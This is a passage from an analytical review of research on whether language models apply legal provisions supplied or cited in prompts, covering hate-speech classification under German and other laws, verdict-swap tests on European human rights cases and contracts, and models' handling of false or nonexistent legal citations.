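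The absence of negative kappas is harder to explain. Leaving out repeats, the tables contain 118 kappas for models, of which 44 lie between .00 and .05 and none is negative. If most of those 44 reflected chance agreement, we would expect about half of them to be negative, though the proportion could be higher or lower because the kappas are based on the same posts.

Other studies do report negative agreement scores. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compares AI judges with human annotators on misconduct by coding agents, reports −.01 and −.02 for two rare kinds of violation. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports −.11 for a pair of annotators who gave the same rating 78.6 percent of the time.

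These scores could have harmless explanations. Twelve of the 44 are printed as .00, the score a model would get by giving the same answer for every post. Others may reflect weak but real agreement from models that flagged nearly everything. In the example, a model would score .03 if it answered "yes" to 145 posts and correctly answered "no" to the other five.

The researchers or their software may also have replaced negative kappas with 0. If that happened before averaging, purely random answers would average about .03 instead of 0, given a standard error of .08. Scores of .28 and above would hardly change, but scores of .03 or .05 may not reflect any real agreement.

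One score also differs between two tables, in both the preprint and the published version. When the prompt quoted the text of § 130, Qwen 2 scored .20 in the main results table and .29 in the table on wrong paragraphs. The study does not explain the difference, which is large enough to affect any comparison of Qwen 2's answers when § 130 was quoted with its answers when other provisions were quoted.

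## Does putting the text of the provision in the prompt make the model apply it?

When a model fails to apply a provision cited only by number, it may be because the model can't link the number to the text. Quoting the text rules out that explanation. Ludwig and colleagues repeated their test with prompts that included the text of the four real but irrelevant provisions, in either the original wording or a simplified version. Command R+'s agreement with the experts' § 130 labels almost disappeared, while most of Qwen 2's remained.

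| Quoted provision | Command R+, original | Command R+, simplified | Qwen 2, original | Qwen 2, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 120, freeing prisoners | .03 | .15 | .16 | .15 |
| § 123, trespass | .07 | .19 | .27 | .22 |
| § 300, serious cases of bribery | .05 | .00 | .27 | .23 |
| § 324, water pollution | .05 | .03 | .34 | .26 |
| § 130, incitement to hatred | .32 | .22 | .20 or .29 | .17 |

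A model that applied the quoted rule would score about 0 in the first four rows. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that supplying the text reduces hallucination, and all sixteen scores in those rows are lower than the same model's score when the prompt gave only the provision's number. The drops varied widely in size. With the original wording, Command R+'s average for the wrong provisions fell from .50 to .05, while Qwen 2's fell from .33 to .26. About two thirds of Qwen 2's drop came from the provision on freeing prisoners, and its score for the water pollution provision barely changed, from .36 to .34. Qwen 2's answers matched the hate-speech experts' more closely when the prompt quoted the law on water pollution than when it quoted the law on hate speech.

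A model's score could fall even if it didn't apply the rule, because the added text might make its verdicts worse in general. Agreement would then fall under any provision, including the right one, § 130, so the scores for § 130 are a check on this.

| Prompt | Command R+, four wrong provisions (average) | Command R+, § 130 | Qwen 2, four wrong provisions (average) | Qwen 2, § 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
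| Number only | .50 | .32 | .33 | .29 |
| Original wording | .05 | .32 | .26 | .20 or .29 |
| Simplified wording | .09 | .22 | .22 | .17 |

Command R+ passes the check. Its agreement dropped sharply under the wrong provisions and held steady under the right one, as expected if the model uses the content of the quoted rule. Qwen 2 fails the check with the simplified wording, because its agreement fell by about the same amount whether the provision was right or wrong. That looks like a general loss of accuracy, with no sign that the model distinguished trespass from incitement.

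### Qwen 2's two scores for § 130

Qwen 2's score for § 130 is .20 in the main results table but .29 in the table on wrong paragraphs. With the original wording, the conclusion about Qwen 2 depends on which score is right.

If .20 is right, quoting the text lowered Qwen 2's score by .09 under the right provision (§ 130) and by .07 on average under the wrong ones, so there is no evidence that it applied the text. If .29 is right, its score under § 130 stayed the same while the others fell slightly, which would be a weak sign that the text mattered.

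The lower number seems more likely to be correct. Someone may have copied the .29 into the wrong row, since Qwen 2's number-only score for § 130 is also .29 and appears a few lines higher in the same column of the table on wrong paragraphs. The five other § 130 scores for these two models are identical in both tables. But this is a guess, and the .29 could also come from a second run.

Ludwig and colleagues' claim therefore holds well for Command R+, and for Qwen 2 it rests on a small difference that may not exist.

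### What the text did for Command R+

Command R+'s good result, a kappa of .05, is compatible with almost any yes-rate, so the model could in principle have called nearly every post punishable as trespass. It more likely answered "no" almost every time, since it divided the same posts fairly sensibly when the prompt quoted § 130, but only the yes-rate could confirm this.

The rate of contradictions points the same way. Quoting the provisions reduced Command R+'s share of contradictory answers about free speech and punishability from 60 to 34 percent. For Qwen 2 the rate rose, from 27 to 38 percent. (Command R+ became more consistent without becoming more accurate overall, since its free-speech verdicts had a kappa of just .04 when the prompt quoted the constitution.)

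The text also didn't help any of the four models in the main experiment judge incitement. Command R+ scored .32 with and without the wording of § 130. Phi-3 dropped from .41 to .17, Llama 3.1 dropped from .05 to .00, and Qwen 2 either dropped or stayed the same. So the quoted text seems to have helped Command R+ recognize that a rule on trespass was irrelevant, which is much easier than judging where § 130 draws the line between contempt and incitement.

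### Statutes made of nonsense words

Why did Qwen 2 keep dividing the posts by something other than the quoted rule? The hateful content may have overwhelmed the rule, or the model may have been bad at following written rules in general. An experiment from 2023 removes the first possibility. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, wrote a program that generates short statutes out of invented words, so that a model can have no opinion about the subject and no memory of the law. One of them, slightly condensed, goes like this:

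- **Section 1001(a).** An infarber is any purentiable or any digirderasters.
- **Section 1001(b).** A purentiable is any packle or any amperseced.
- **Section 1001(c).** A digirderasters is any artion or any irtityrating.

The prompt adds that Emma is an artion and asks whether section 1001(b) applies to her. Subsection (b) covers packles and ampersecedes. Emma is neither, so the answer is no. She does fall under the statute through other subsections, because an artion is a digirderasters under (c) and a digirderasters is an infarber under (a).

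GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model before ChatGPT, worked out that an artion is a type of digirderasters. It then concluded that section 1001(b) applied to Emma, which doesn't follow.

On statutes of this size, GPT-3 answered 78 percent of the questions correctly. Across 9,000 questions with nonsense words, it made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no". Half of the questions called for a "no", and GPT-3 got about half of those wrong, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the rest.

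Some part of the statute covered the person in each of these questions, and the only issue was whether it was the cited subsection. This is close to citing a paragraph on trespass for a hateful post, where some rule fits the facts but the prompt cites a different one. GPT-3 tended to answer "yes" even when the cited subsection didn't apply, although the questions contained nothing hateful.

GPT-3 did much better when Blair-Stanek and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt than when the prompt only quoted the rule. With the examples, it correctly answered all 1,000 questions about the simplest statutes, but only 81 percent of those about the largest ones.

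The same researchers also tested GPT-3 on 100 yes/no questions about real US tax law. It got 38 percent right without the statute, which is worse than guessing, and 71 percent with it. The gain disappeared when the prompt also contained four solved cases. GPT-3 then got 48 percent right with the statute and 53 percent without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

Part of the gain must come from how little GPT-3 knew about section numbers. When asked to recite 530 sections of federal law by number, it wrote convincing legal prose that had almost nothing to do with the number. Blair-Stanek and colleagues ranked the real sections of each title by their similarity to the recited text. A score of 0 means the requested section ranked first, and .5 is the expected score if the number had no influence. The average was .48. A prompt with only the section number therefore gave GPT-3 very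 little information about the provision, and German paragraph numbers may have been just as uninformative for the models of 2024.

### Finding that every provision applies

The bias towards "yes" also appears with real offences. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked it to identify the charge. In one part of the study, a search system collected the charges from similar past cases, and the researchers made sure that the true charge was always among them. For each charge, ChatGPT received the article that defines it and had to answer yes or no to whether the defendant was guilty.

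ChatGPT recognised 94.46 percent of the true charges, but only 27.31 percent of the charges it named were correct. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that it named about 3.5 charges for the average defendant, where the dataset records one.

These wrong charges all came from similar cases, so they were much closer to the facts than water pollution is to a hateful post. A careful law student might hesitate over some of them. Yet when ChatGPT had to choose from a list of candidate charges, without the articles, it named the right one in 62 percent of cases. Part of the trouble may therefore be that a yes/no question doesn't make the model compare provisions. Shui and colleagues did not repeat the yes/no questions without the articles, so we can't tell whether the text helped or hurt, or by how much.

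Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, got a similar imbalance with hate speech. Their prompts quoted definitions from Canadian criminal law, human rights codes and the rules of social media platforms, eleven in all. Taking one definition at a time, GPT-3.5 caught 96.5 percent of the violations, but only 30 percent of its "yes" answers were correct. (Violations were rare in this dataset, and random answers would have been correct 6 percent of the time, so 30 percent is less dismal than it looks.)

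GPT-4 saw all the definitions at once and had to explain its answers. Of its "yes" answers, 44 percent were correct, compared with 19 percent for GPT-3.5 when it also had to explain. But GPT-4 caught 68 percent of the violations, fewer than GPT-3.5 did. In one of its errors, it cited the offence of advocating genocide for a degrading post that called women objects one can buy, even though the prompt included the definition of that offence. Ludwig and colleagues cite this study as consistent with their own finding that models struggle with the details of a statute.

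### Three countries' laws on the same tweets

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether a model responds to one hate-speech law rather than to hate speech in general. Three experts judged whether each of 100 hateful tweets was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. A tweet's score was the number of experts who said yes, from 0 to 3. Two models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 70B, then rated the tweets on the same scale, with or without the full text of the law and with different numbers of solved examples.

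The researchers conclude that the models often failed to use the laws and relied more on what they had learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They also write that adding the law reduced the error in most cases, which is true by a narrow margin. In the 30 comparisons their tables allow, the average error with the law was lower in 16, higher in 13 and the same in one. Without solved examples, it was lower in three and higher in three.

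The errors were also large. A program that rated every tweet 0 would have been off by .76 points on average under Greek and Italian law and by .68 under UK law. With the law in the prompt but no examples, the two models were off by between 1.07 and 1.94 points. A model that never rated a tweet too high would do at least as well as the program, so these models must have rated many tweets too high. With both examples and the law, the best results were off by around .57 points, which is better than the program.

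These results support the conclusion that the legal text had little reliable effect. The verdicts may plausibly have come from pretraining instead, but the error scores can't show this. Agreement among the experts was also limited, with kappas averaging .19 for Greek law and a little over .4 for the other two. It is therefore hard to say what a model that applied the text perfectly would have scored, especially under Greek law.

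### When the definition changes the right answer

Two June 2026 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology avoid some of this ambiguity by using HateCheck, a collection of short constructed posts whose features are known in advance. In *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) worked out the correct label for about 3,600 posts under each of six definitions of hate speech. Two came from Bulgarian and Croatian law, two from Meta's and Reddit's policies, and two from an academic framework.

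The Bulgarian definition is the most useful here because it doesn't protect people on grounds of gender, disability or sexual orientation. Almost anyone would call a vicious post about women hateful, but it is not hate speech under that definition. A model asked to apply the definition to such a post is in much the same position as one asked to judge a hateful post under trespass law, except that the mismatch is harder to spot.

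Bunovska asked two small models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B, to classify each post with and without the definition. Adding the Bulgarian text changed 10 percent of Flan-T5's verdicts and 5 percent of Qwen's. Most of these changes corrected errors (91 percent for Flan-T5 and 84 percent for Qwen).

Including the definition in the prompt changed far too few of the models' answers. Without it, Flan-T5 wrongly flagged 66 percent of the posts that don't count as hate speech under the Bulgarian text, compared with 54 percent when the definition was included. Qwen's error rate on these posts fell from 82 to 77 percent. Both models seem to have started from their own broad idea of hate speech and moved only slightly towards the definition they were supposed to apply.

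How much a definition in the prompt changes a model's answers varies by model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) had earlier compared prompts with and without a definition, and Bunovska reads its results the same way. The other Delft thesis, Dragomir's *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (2026), tested seven definitions on two somewhat larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One definition was based on the Croatian criminal code and focused on public incitement to violence or hatred, while a more basic one asked only for abusive or insulting language against a protected group.

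Based on the counts in the thesis, Qwen's yes-rate fell from 75 percent under the basic definition to 63 percent under the Croatian legal definition of incitement. Llama's rose from 80 to 82 percent, although one would expect fewer posts to meet the Croatian test.

Dragomir kept the same labels for all seven definitions, so the overall accuracy figures (between 84 and 86 percent for Llama) can't show whether a model followed each one. But one definition explicitly excludes statements that refer to hate speech or criticise it, so a post that quotes an insult to condemn it should get a "no". Llama got 22 percent of such quotations right under this definition, up from 3 percent under the basic definition, but it still flagged nearly four out of five of the posts that the definition excluded. Qwen got 47 percent right.

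All these models are small by current standards, and Bunovska limited hers to answering 1 or 0. A model with no room to work through the elements of a definition may well default to a quick overall classification of the post.

### Stronger models with the law in front of them

The results look very different for large models that reason before they answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that two other researchers had written for an experiment with 61 US federal judges. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident sues the driver, a friend. The court has put the non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering, at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

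The answer depends on which state's court hears the case. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which here is the state where both people live. If the accident happened in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, the passenger gets $250,000 in a Wyoming court and the full $750,000 in a South Dakota court.

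The case file contained an earlier judge's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of every statute and decision they cited. The experiment varied the court, the place of the accident, and which of the two people was more sympathetic. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the federal judges did so 52 percent of the time. Some older models without a reasoning stage did slightly worse than the judges.

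The 52 percent may understate a little how well the judges applied the law, since "most significant relationship" is a flexible standard and Posner and Saran grant that some judges may have been using the discretion it allows. The models' 100 percent is still impressive. The correct answer changed with the court, so a model that responded only to the facts, or to sympathy for one party, could not have achieved that score.

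It is less clear that the text in the file made the difference. The Wyoming and South Dakota rules are real, and GPT-5 may well have learned them in training, in which case its training and the supplied text supported the same answer. The two memoranda also stated which rules were in dispute, so the model never had to detect an irrelevant provision.

When a law changes, its current text differs from what a model learned in training, and the evidence that models apply the current text is less encouraging. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about Korean law, cites the 2025 benchmark LawShift, in which Han and colleagues found that models often failed to adjust their judgments after legislators revised a statute.

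## Does the verdict change when the cited authority is swapped?

Ludwig and colleagues compared models' verdicts under the wrong paragraph with experts' labels for the right one. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) used a more direct test. They asked seven models about the same facts twice, first under one provision and then under an unrelated one. They use *authority* to mean a legal source that a decision rests on, such as a provision or an earlier judgment. Their main measure, *verdict-swap sensitivity*, is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the authority changes.

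The models usually named the authority cited in the question, but they often gave the same verdict when that authority changed. Some of those unchanged verdicts were correct, so the headline rates are hard to interpret. The clearest evidence comes from cases where swapping the authority changes the correct answer. In those cases, the models kept the same verdict between 33 and 79 percent of the time.

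### Article 8 and Article 3

Sadhu and colleagues illustrate the method with a case in which prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. One prompt asks whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and a second gives the same facts but asks about Article 3.

Article 8 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only if the law permits it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. A model that applies both articles should find a violation of Article 8 and, on these facts, probably none of Article 3, which would count as one changed verdict.

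The example closely resembles a real judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Szuluk v. the United Kingdom* (2009). Edward Szuluk, a prisoner who had suffered a brain haemorrhage, wanted to write confidentially to an outside specialist, but the prison's medical officer read the letters. The court unanimously found a violation of Article 8. Szuluk had not alleged a violation of Article 3, so the court made no finding on it.

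A "no" in the data is not always a court's decision. *LexGLUE (2021)*, the benchmark collection that supplied the European cases, lists the articles that the court found violated in each case. If Article 3 is missing from the list, the court may have rejected a complaint under it, or nobody may have made one. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases (2022)* treats predicting which articles an applicant alleged as closer to recognising a topic than to deciding a violation. For letters and torture, the assumed "no" is still quite safe.

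### The procedure and the main results

For the European cases, the procedure went like this:

1. Take the facts of a case and ask about Article 8. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step, name the authority it relies on, and finish with "violation" or "no violation".
2. Give the same facts with Article 3 in place of Article 8.
3. Compare the two verdicts.

Each comparison used about 30 cases. In the European comparisons, a violation was the correct answer in half the cases. The seven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They have 8 to 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

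Sadhu and colleagues also adapted the test to three other tasks:

| Task | What they swapped | Verdict-swap sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The Convention article | 31.0 to 65.5% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The subject area, such as criminal procedure | 30.0 to 76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation that the contract might contain | 43.3 to 50.0% |
| US precedents | The name of the cited case | 0.0 to 21.7% |

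The first two rows cover two pairs of authorities each. The second European pair was Article 6, on fair trials, and Article 14, on discrimination. All five models tested on both European pairs changed their verdicts more often with the second pair. Gemma-3-12B's rate rose from 36.7 to 63.3 percent, so the measure depends a good deal on the choice of authorities.

### Naming an authority without depending on it

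When asked to justify a verdict, the models named the correct authority, meaning the one the question asked about, in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. The question already contained the name and the instructions required the model to name its authority, so a high score mostly shows that the model could repeat part of the prompt. Most answers repeated the name in their first sentence.

A model can cite an authority correctly without basing its verdict on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions (2024)* gives the example of an answer that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document. The citation is correct if the document contains that fact. But the model may have got the answer from its training and then attached a document that matched, in which case it would have given the same answer with a different document.

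When a model writes "under Article 8, this is a violation," the citation alone doesn't show that the article affected the verdict, though a lawyer would normally assume it did. The same model might also write "under Article 3, this is a violation" about the same letters. One has to change the cited authority to find out whether the verdict depends on it.

### Why an unchanged verdict can be right

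If a prison doesn't mistreat prisoners or read their letters, "no violation" is correct under both the article against ill-treatment and the one protecting correspondence. A perfect model would therefore leave many verdicts unchanged when the cited article is swapped, and the share of verdicts that should change in a sample is rarely 100 percent.

Let d be the share of cases in which the two correct answers differ. Let s₁ be the rate at which a model changes its verdict in those cases, and s₂ the rate at which it does so in the others. Its overall sensitivity is then

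s = d·s₁ + (1 − d)·s₂

A perfect model has s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so its overall sensitivity equals d. If none of the 30 European cases violated Article 3, d would be 50 percent, because 15 of them violated Article 8. Sadhu and colleagues don't report d for this sample, so the models' scores of 31.0 to 58.6 percent with these two articles could be too low, too high or about right.

On the Supreme Court task, one can at least work out a minimum. The model has to say whether an opinion is mainly about criminal procedure, and then whether it is mainly about economic activity. No opinion has both as its main subject, so the answer should change for every criminal-procedure opinion. If these made up half the sample, a perfect model would score at least 50 percent. Qwen3-14B scored 30.0 percent, or nine changes, so it missed at least six. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 scored 76.7 percent, which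 could be entirely correct if eight of the other opinions were about economic activity. (Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that a subject area is hardly an authority. Judges don't decide a case by applying "economic activity" to it.)

In the precedent task, the model reads an excerpt from a court decision and picks which of five statements describes what an earlier case held. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. The correct statement presumably stays the same, so low sensitivity is desirable here. Qwen3-8B never changed its choice in 18 usable cases. Sadhu and colleagues say the name may be redundant when the excerpt contains enough to identify the holding.

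In *Verdict Without the Rule (2026)*, five models checked compliance with regulations after the rules they were given had been deleted, replaced or negated, and many correct verdicts stayed the same. But in cases where the rule decided the outcome, sensitivity to a replaced rule rose to between .73 and 1.00. Many of the unchanged verdicts in the other cases may therefore have been harmless.

### Three controls on the European cases

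Sadhu and colleagues used Article 8 and Article 3 in three further comparisons on five models. The bottom row gives the rate for a model that always answers correctly.

| Model | Article 8 question reworded | Placeholder instead of Article 8 | Article 3 instead of Article 8 | Same swap, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 51.7% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
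| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Always correct | 0% | about 50% | not reported | 100% |

Some verdicts change even when the legal question doesn't. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked leading models of the time identical questions from real cases, using settings that should make answers as repeatable as possible. The models still sometimes changed which party they named as the winner.

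To measure this kind of instability, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning. Verdicts changed in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of cases. At least one verdict must be wrong in each of those cases, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the model uses the article. The swap to Article 3 changed verdicts more than twice as often in every model, so the article probably had some influence beyond the change in wording.

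Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the article with a placeholder authority that has no legal standing, to test whether models react to a particular authority or to any change at all. Between 10.0 and 51.7 percent of verdicts changed on the European cases, and between 26.7 and 43.3 percent on the Supreme Court opinions. Both Qwen models changed their European verdicts more often for the placeholder than for Article 3, which looks like a problem if the placeholder is only supposed to measure noise.

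The rate of changed verdicts isn't a clean measure of noise. Nobody can violate an authority that has no legal standing, just as nobody can commit an offence under § 1000, so the correct verdict after the swap is always "no violation". A model that had correctly found 15 violations of Article 8 should therefore change all 15 verdicts. A high rate may mean that the model noticed there was nothing to apply or that the odd question confused it, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

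Gemma's low rate, three changed verdicts out of 30, is easier to interpret. Under Article 8 it answered 20 cases correctly. Only 15 of the 30 cases had no violation, so it must have found at least five violations. At most three of those findings could have changed, so Gemma still found a violation in at least two cases after the switch to an authority that can't be violated. The true number could be much higher, but we would need the yes-rate to know.

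The most useful control uses a new sample of cases in which the state violated exactly one of the two articles. Swapping the articles should then always change the verdict, so a model that gives the same verdict for both is wrong about one of them. In the rewording and placeholder controls, an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the model made an error.

The five models changed their European verdicts in 21.4 to 53.3 percent of these cases. On a similar selection of Supreme Court opinions, the range was 33.3 to 66.7 percent. Deciding each answer by coin toss would change the verdict about 50 percent of the time.

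Sadhu and colleagues point out that sensitivity rose for three of the five models on each task, compared with the original sample. I find it more telling that the rise was small. The average went from about 40 to 44 percent on the European cases and from 44 to 47 percent on the Supreme Court opinions. Models that followed the cited authority should have changed their verdicts far more often once every case required it.

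### Contracts show both kinds of error

The contract task allows a closer look, because the cases with differing answers come from the original sample of 30. The documents are confidentiality agreements, and the two questions were whether the agreement requires notice when the law compels someone to disclose information, and whether it bans soliciting, such as poaching the other side's staff.

The correct answers differed for 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have a sensitivity of 40 percent. All six models tested scored higher, between 43.3 and 50.0 percent. They changed their answers slightly too often overall, yet not often enough where a change was needed. Subtracting the second group from the total gives the following counts:

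| Model | Changed when it should | Changed when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |

Some totals are lower because a model didn't always give a readable verdict. Overall, the models changed their answer 64 percent of the time when they should have and 34 percent of the time when they shouldn't have, so the obligation in the question clearly had some effect. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which changed its answer at almost the same rate in both cases.

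A perfect model would have scored even lower than Qwen3-8B's 43.3 percent. A reader who saw only that headline figure might wrongly conclude that Qwen3-8B ignored the obligation more than half the time.

### An error is not proof of disregard

When the correct answers differ under the two authorities, an unchanged verdict is wrong under one of them, but the model may still have used both. In *Szuluk*, England's Court of Appeal accepted that reading the letters interfered with the prisoner's Article 8 rights but found the interference proportionate. The Strasbourg court later disagreed and found a violation. A model that reasoned as the Court of Appeal did would answer "no violation" under both Article 8 and Article 3, and would score as insensitive to the swap even though it had considered Article 8 carefully.

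Conversely, a model can change its verdict and be wrong both times. It might find that reading the letters violated Article 3 but not Article 8. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test of legal models that separates changes that should alter a verdict from changes that shouldn't. Its formula for the first group has the same weakness, since it counts any new verdict, right or wrong. The paper reports a separate score for whether the model chose the correct statutes.

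Chen and colleagues count misleading references to inapplicable or invented statutes among the changes that should not alter the result. That is right for their task, in which the model has to work out which law applies to the facts. But if a prompt asks whether a post is punishable under § 1000 specifically, the invented reference is part of the question and should change the answer.

### Swapping compared with kappa

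Suppose again that an expert finds 50 of 150 posts punishable under § 130, and that a model judges all 150 under § 130 and then under § 1000. Kappa measures agreement between the § 1000 verdicts and the expert's § 130 labels. The swap test compares the model's two verdicts on each of the 50 punishable posts, where the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no".

| The model's answers | Kappa under § 1000 | Verdicts changed on the 50 posts |
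|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 0 | 100% |
| "Yes" to everything, both times | 0 | 0% |
| "No" to everything, both times | 0 | 0% |
| The same 60 yeses both times, 40 on the expert's posts | .57 | 0% |
| A coin toss for every answer | about 0 | about 50% |

Only kappa identifies the model that keeps judging hatefulness whichever paragraph is cited. The swap test can distinguish the perfect model from the one that flags everything, which kappa can't do. But it gives a model that answers at random half the full score, and when a model's verdicts don't change with the paragraph, it can't show what they are based on.

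Ludwig and colleagues could run the swap test on the answers they already have. The main difficulty is that a model has to classify a post as punishable under § 130 before a swap can change its verdict, and Command R+ and Qwen 2 weren't very accurate even at that.

### How far the results reach

With 30 cases, one changed verdict moves the result by more than three percentage points. In the comparison of Article 8 with Article 3, the 95 percent interval is 13.8 to 48.3 percent for Qwen3-14B and 41.4 to 75.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. McNemar's test found a nominally significant difference in only two of 15 pairs of models on these cases, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results therefore give little support for ranking the models. The contract counts are smaller still, and the six models judged the same agreements, so pooling their verdicts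 doesn't make the sample six times as large.

The bigger problem is that swapping the authority also changes the question. "Did the state violate Article 8?" and "Did the state violate Article 3?" concern different topics, so a model could answer both correctly by associating letters with correspondence and not with torture, without applying the conditions of either article. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully remove this confound. Replacing only the name of a precedent avoids it, but then the right answer probably doesn't change. Negating a rule, as *Verdict Without the Rule* did, seems more promising because it changes the rule's content while keeping the topic the same.

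Larger size and legal training didn't reliably help. Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the highest sensitivity on the Supreme Court task but only 40.0 percent with Articles 8 and 3, well within the range of the smaller models. Legal-Δ-14B, which its developers trained for legal reasoning by rewarding good answers, scored 33.3 percent with those articles, though this may not be its true score because Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it on a substitute base model. Outside law, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations (2026)* similarly reports that training search agents to give correct answers had no detectable effect on whether their citations were the real source of what they wrote. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the training rewarded the answers and not the citations.

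All seven models are much weaker than the strongest available in 2026. Posner and Saran's car-accident case was in effect also a swap test, because the governing rule changed with the court. GPT-5 passed it every time.

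## Do models notice that a cited provision is false?

Sadhu and colleagues swapped Article 8 for Article 3, both of which are real. But someone who asks about § 1000, or who thinks the trespass paragraph covers hate speech, has a fact wrong, and a good answer would correct it. How often models do so depends heavily on how well they know the law. In a July 2026 test, they avoided being misled in about nine in ten answers about European data-protection law, but in only half of those about Saudi law.

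Falsified texts are much harder for them. When researchers altered the wording of EU legal acts, six of seven models scored below random guessing.

### Questions about articles that do not exist

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three freely accessible models on two laws. One was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has 99 articles. The other was Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43. Each law got 60 questions, in English and in Arabic:

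| Type of question | Number per law | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 | Which GDPR article governs erasure? | Article 17 |
| True premise | 9 | Does this article govern this subject? (It does.) | Yes |
| False premise | 9 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification? | No, it governs data portability |
| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline? | None |

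The instructions told the models to answer only from the actual articles. They also explicitly allowed the models to say that no such article exists or that they were unsure, so a wrong article number can't come from a forced choice. The number-only prompt that Ludwig and colleagues publish has no such option.

Alrajeh planned to collect 720 answers but got 372 because of usage limits on the free services. Only 55 of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions ran in random order, so the missing answers shouldn't favour either law, but they make the results less precise.

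On the trap questions, the models correctly declined to name an article in 89.3 percent of the GDPR answers and 50.0 percent of the Saudi ones. With 118 trap answers in all, those percentages correspond to 50 of 56 and 31 of 62. The language of the question made almost no difference.

On the direct questions, the models named the right GDPR article at least 94 percent of the time, but the right Saudi article only 7 to 40 percent of the time. This difference probably explains much of the gap on the traps, because recognizing that no article of a law grants a right to data portability requires a fair idea of what all the articles do.

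Lack of knowledge only partly explains these errors, because "unsure" also counted as a correct answer to a trap question. The models often named an article instead and stated high confidence in it. Across all question types, 91 percent of the wrong citations came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1.

Some traps asked about a real rule but attributed it to the wrong legal text. The Saudi law's implementing regulations, not the law itself, set the 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. In six of nine answers to traps of this kind, the model said an article of the law set the deadline. The sample is tiny, but the mistake is understandable because the model has learned a correct fact and the question gives the wrong source for it.

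The false-premise questions pair a real article with the wrong subject, so they are the closest to asking whether a hateful post is punishable under the trespass paragraph. The models accepted the wrong pairing in 10 of 52 answers (19.2 percent) and rejected it in 33 (63.5 percent). The rest were presumably "unsure" or unreadable.

The models accepted only 10 of the 52 wrong citations, but this alone doesn't show that they recognized the errors, because a model that always said "no" would have accepted none. On the true-premise questions, they confirmed just 57.7 percent of the correct citations. They therefore said "yes" about three times as often to a correct citation as to a wrong one, which shows some knowledge. However, when they failed to confirm a correct citation, a user might go looking for an error that isn't there.

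Alrajeh's closest equivalent to § 1000 is Article 32 of the Saudi law, whose content was repealed by an amendment that left the number in place. Two of the four answers about it described a substantive rule. With only four answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

None of the benchmark's questions cites a number that the law never had, so the benchmark can't show whether models would find such a number easier or harder to catch than a wrong pairing. It might be easier because a model only needs to know roughly where the law ends. It might be harder because the model will have seen nothing about the number that could contradict the question.

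### Dissents that no judge wrote

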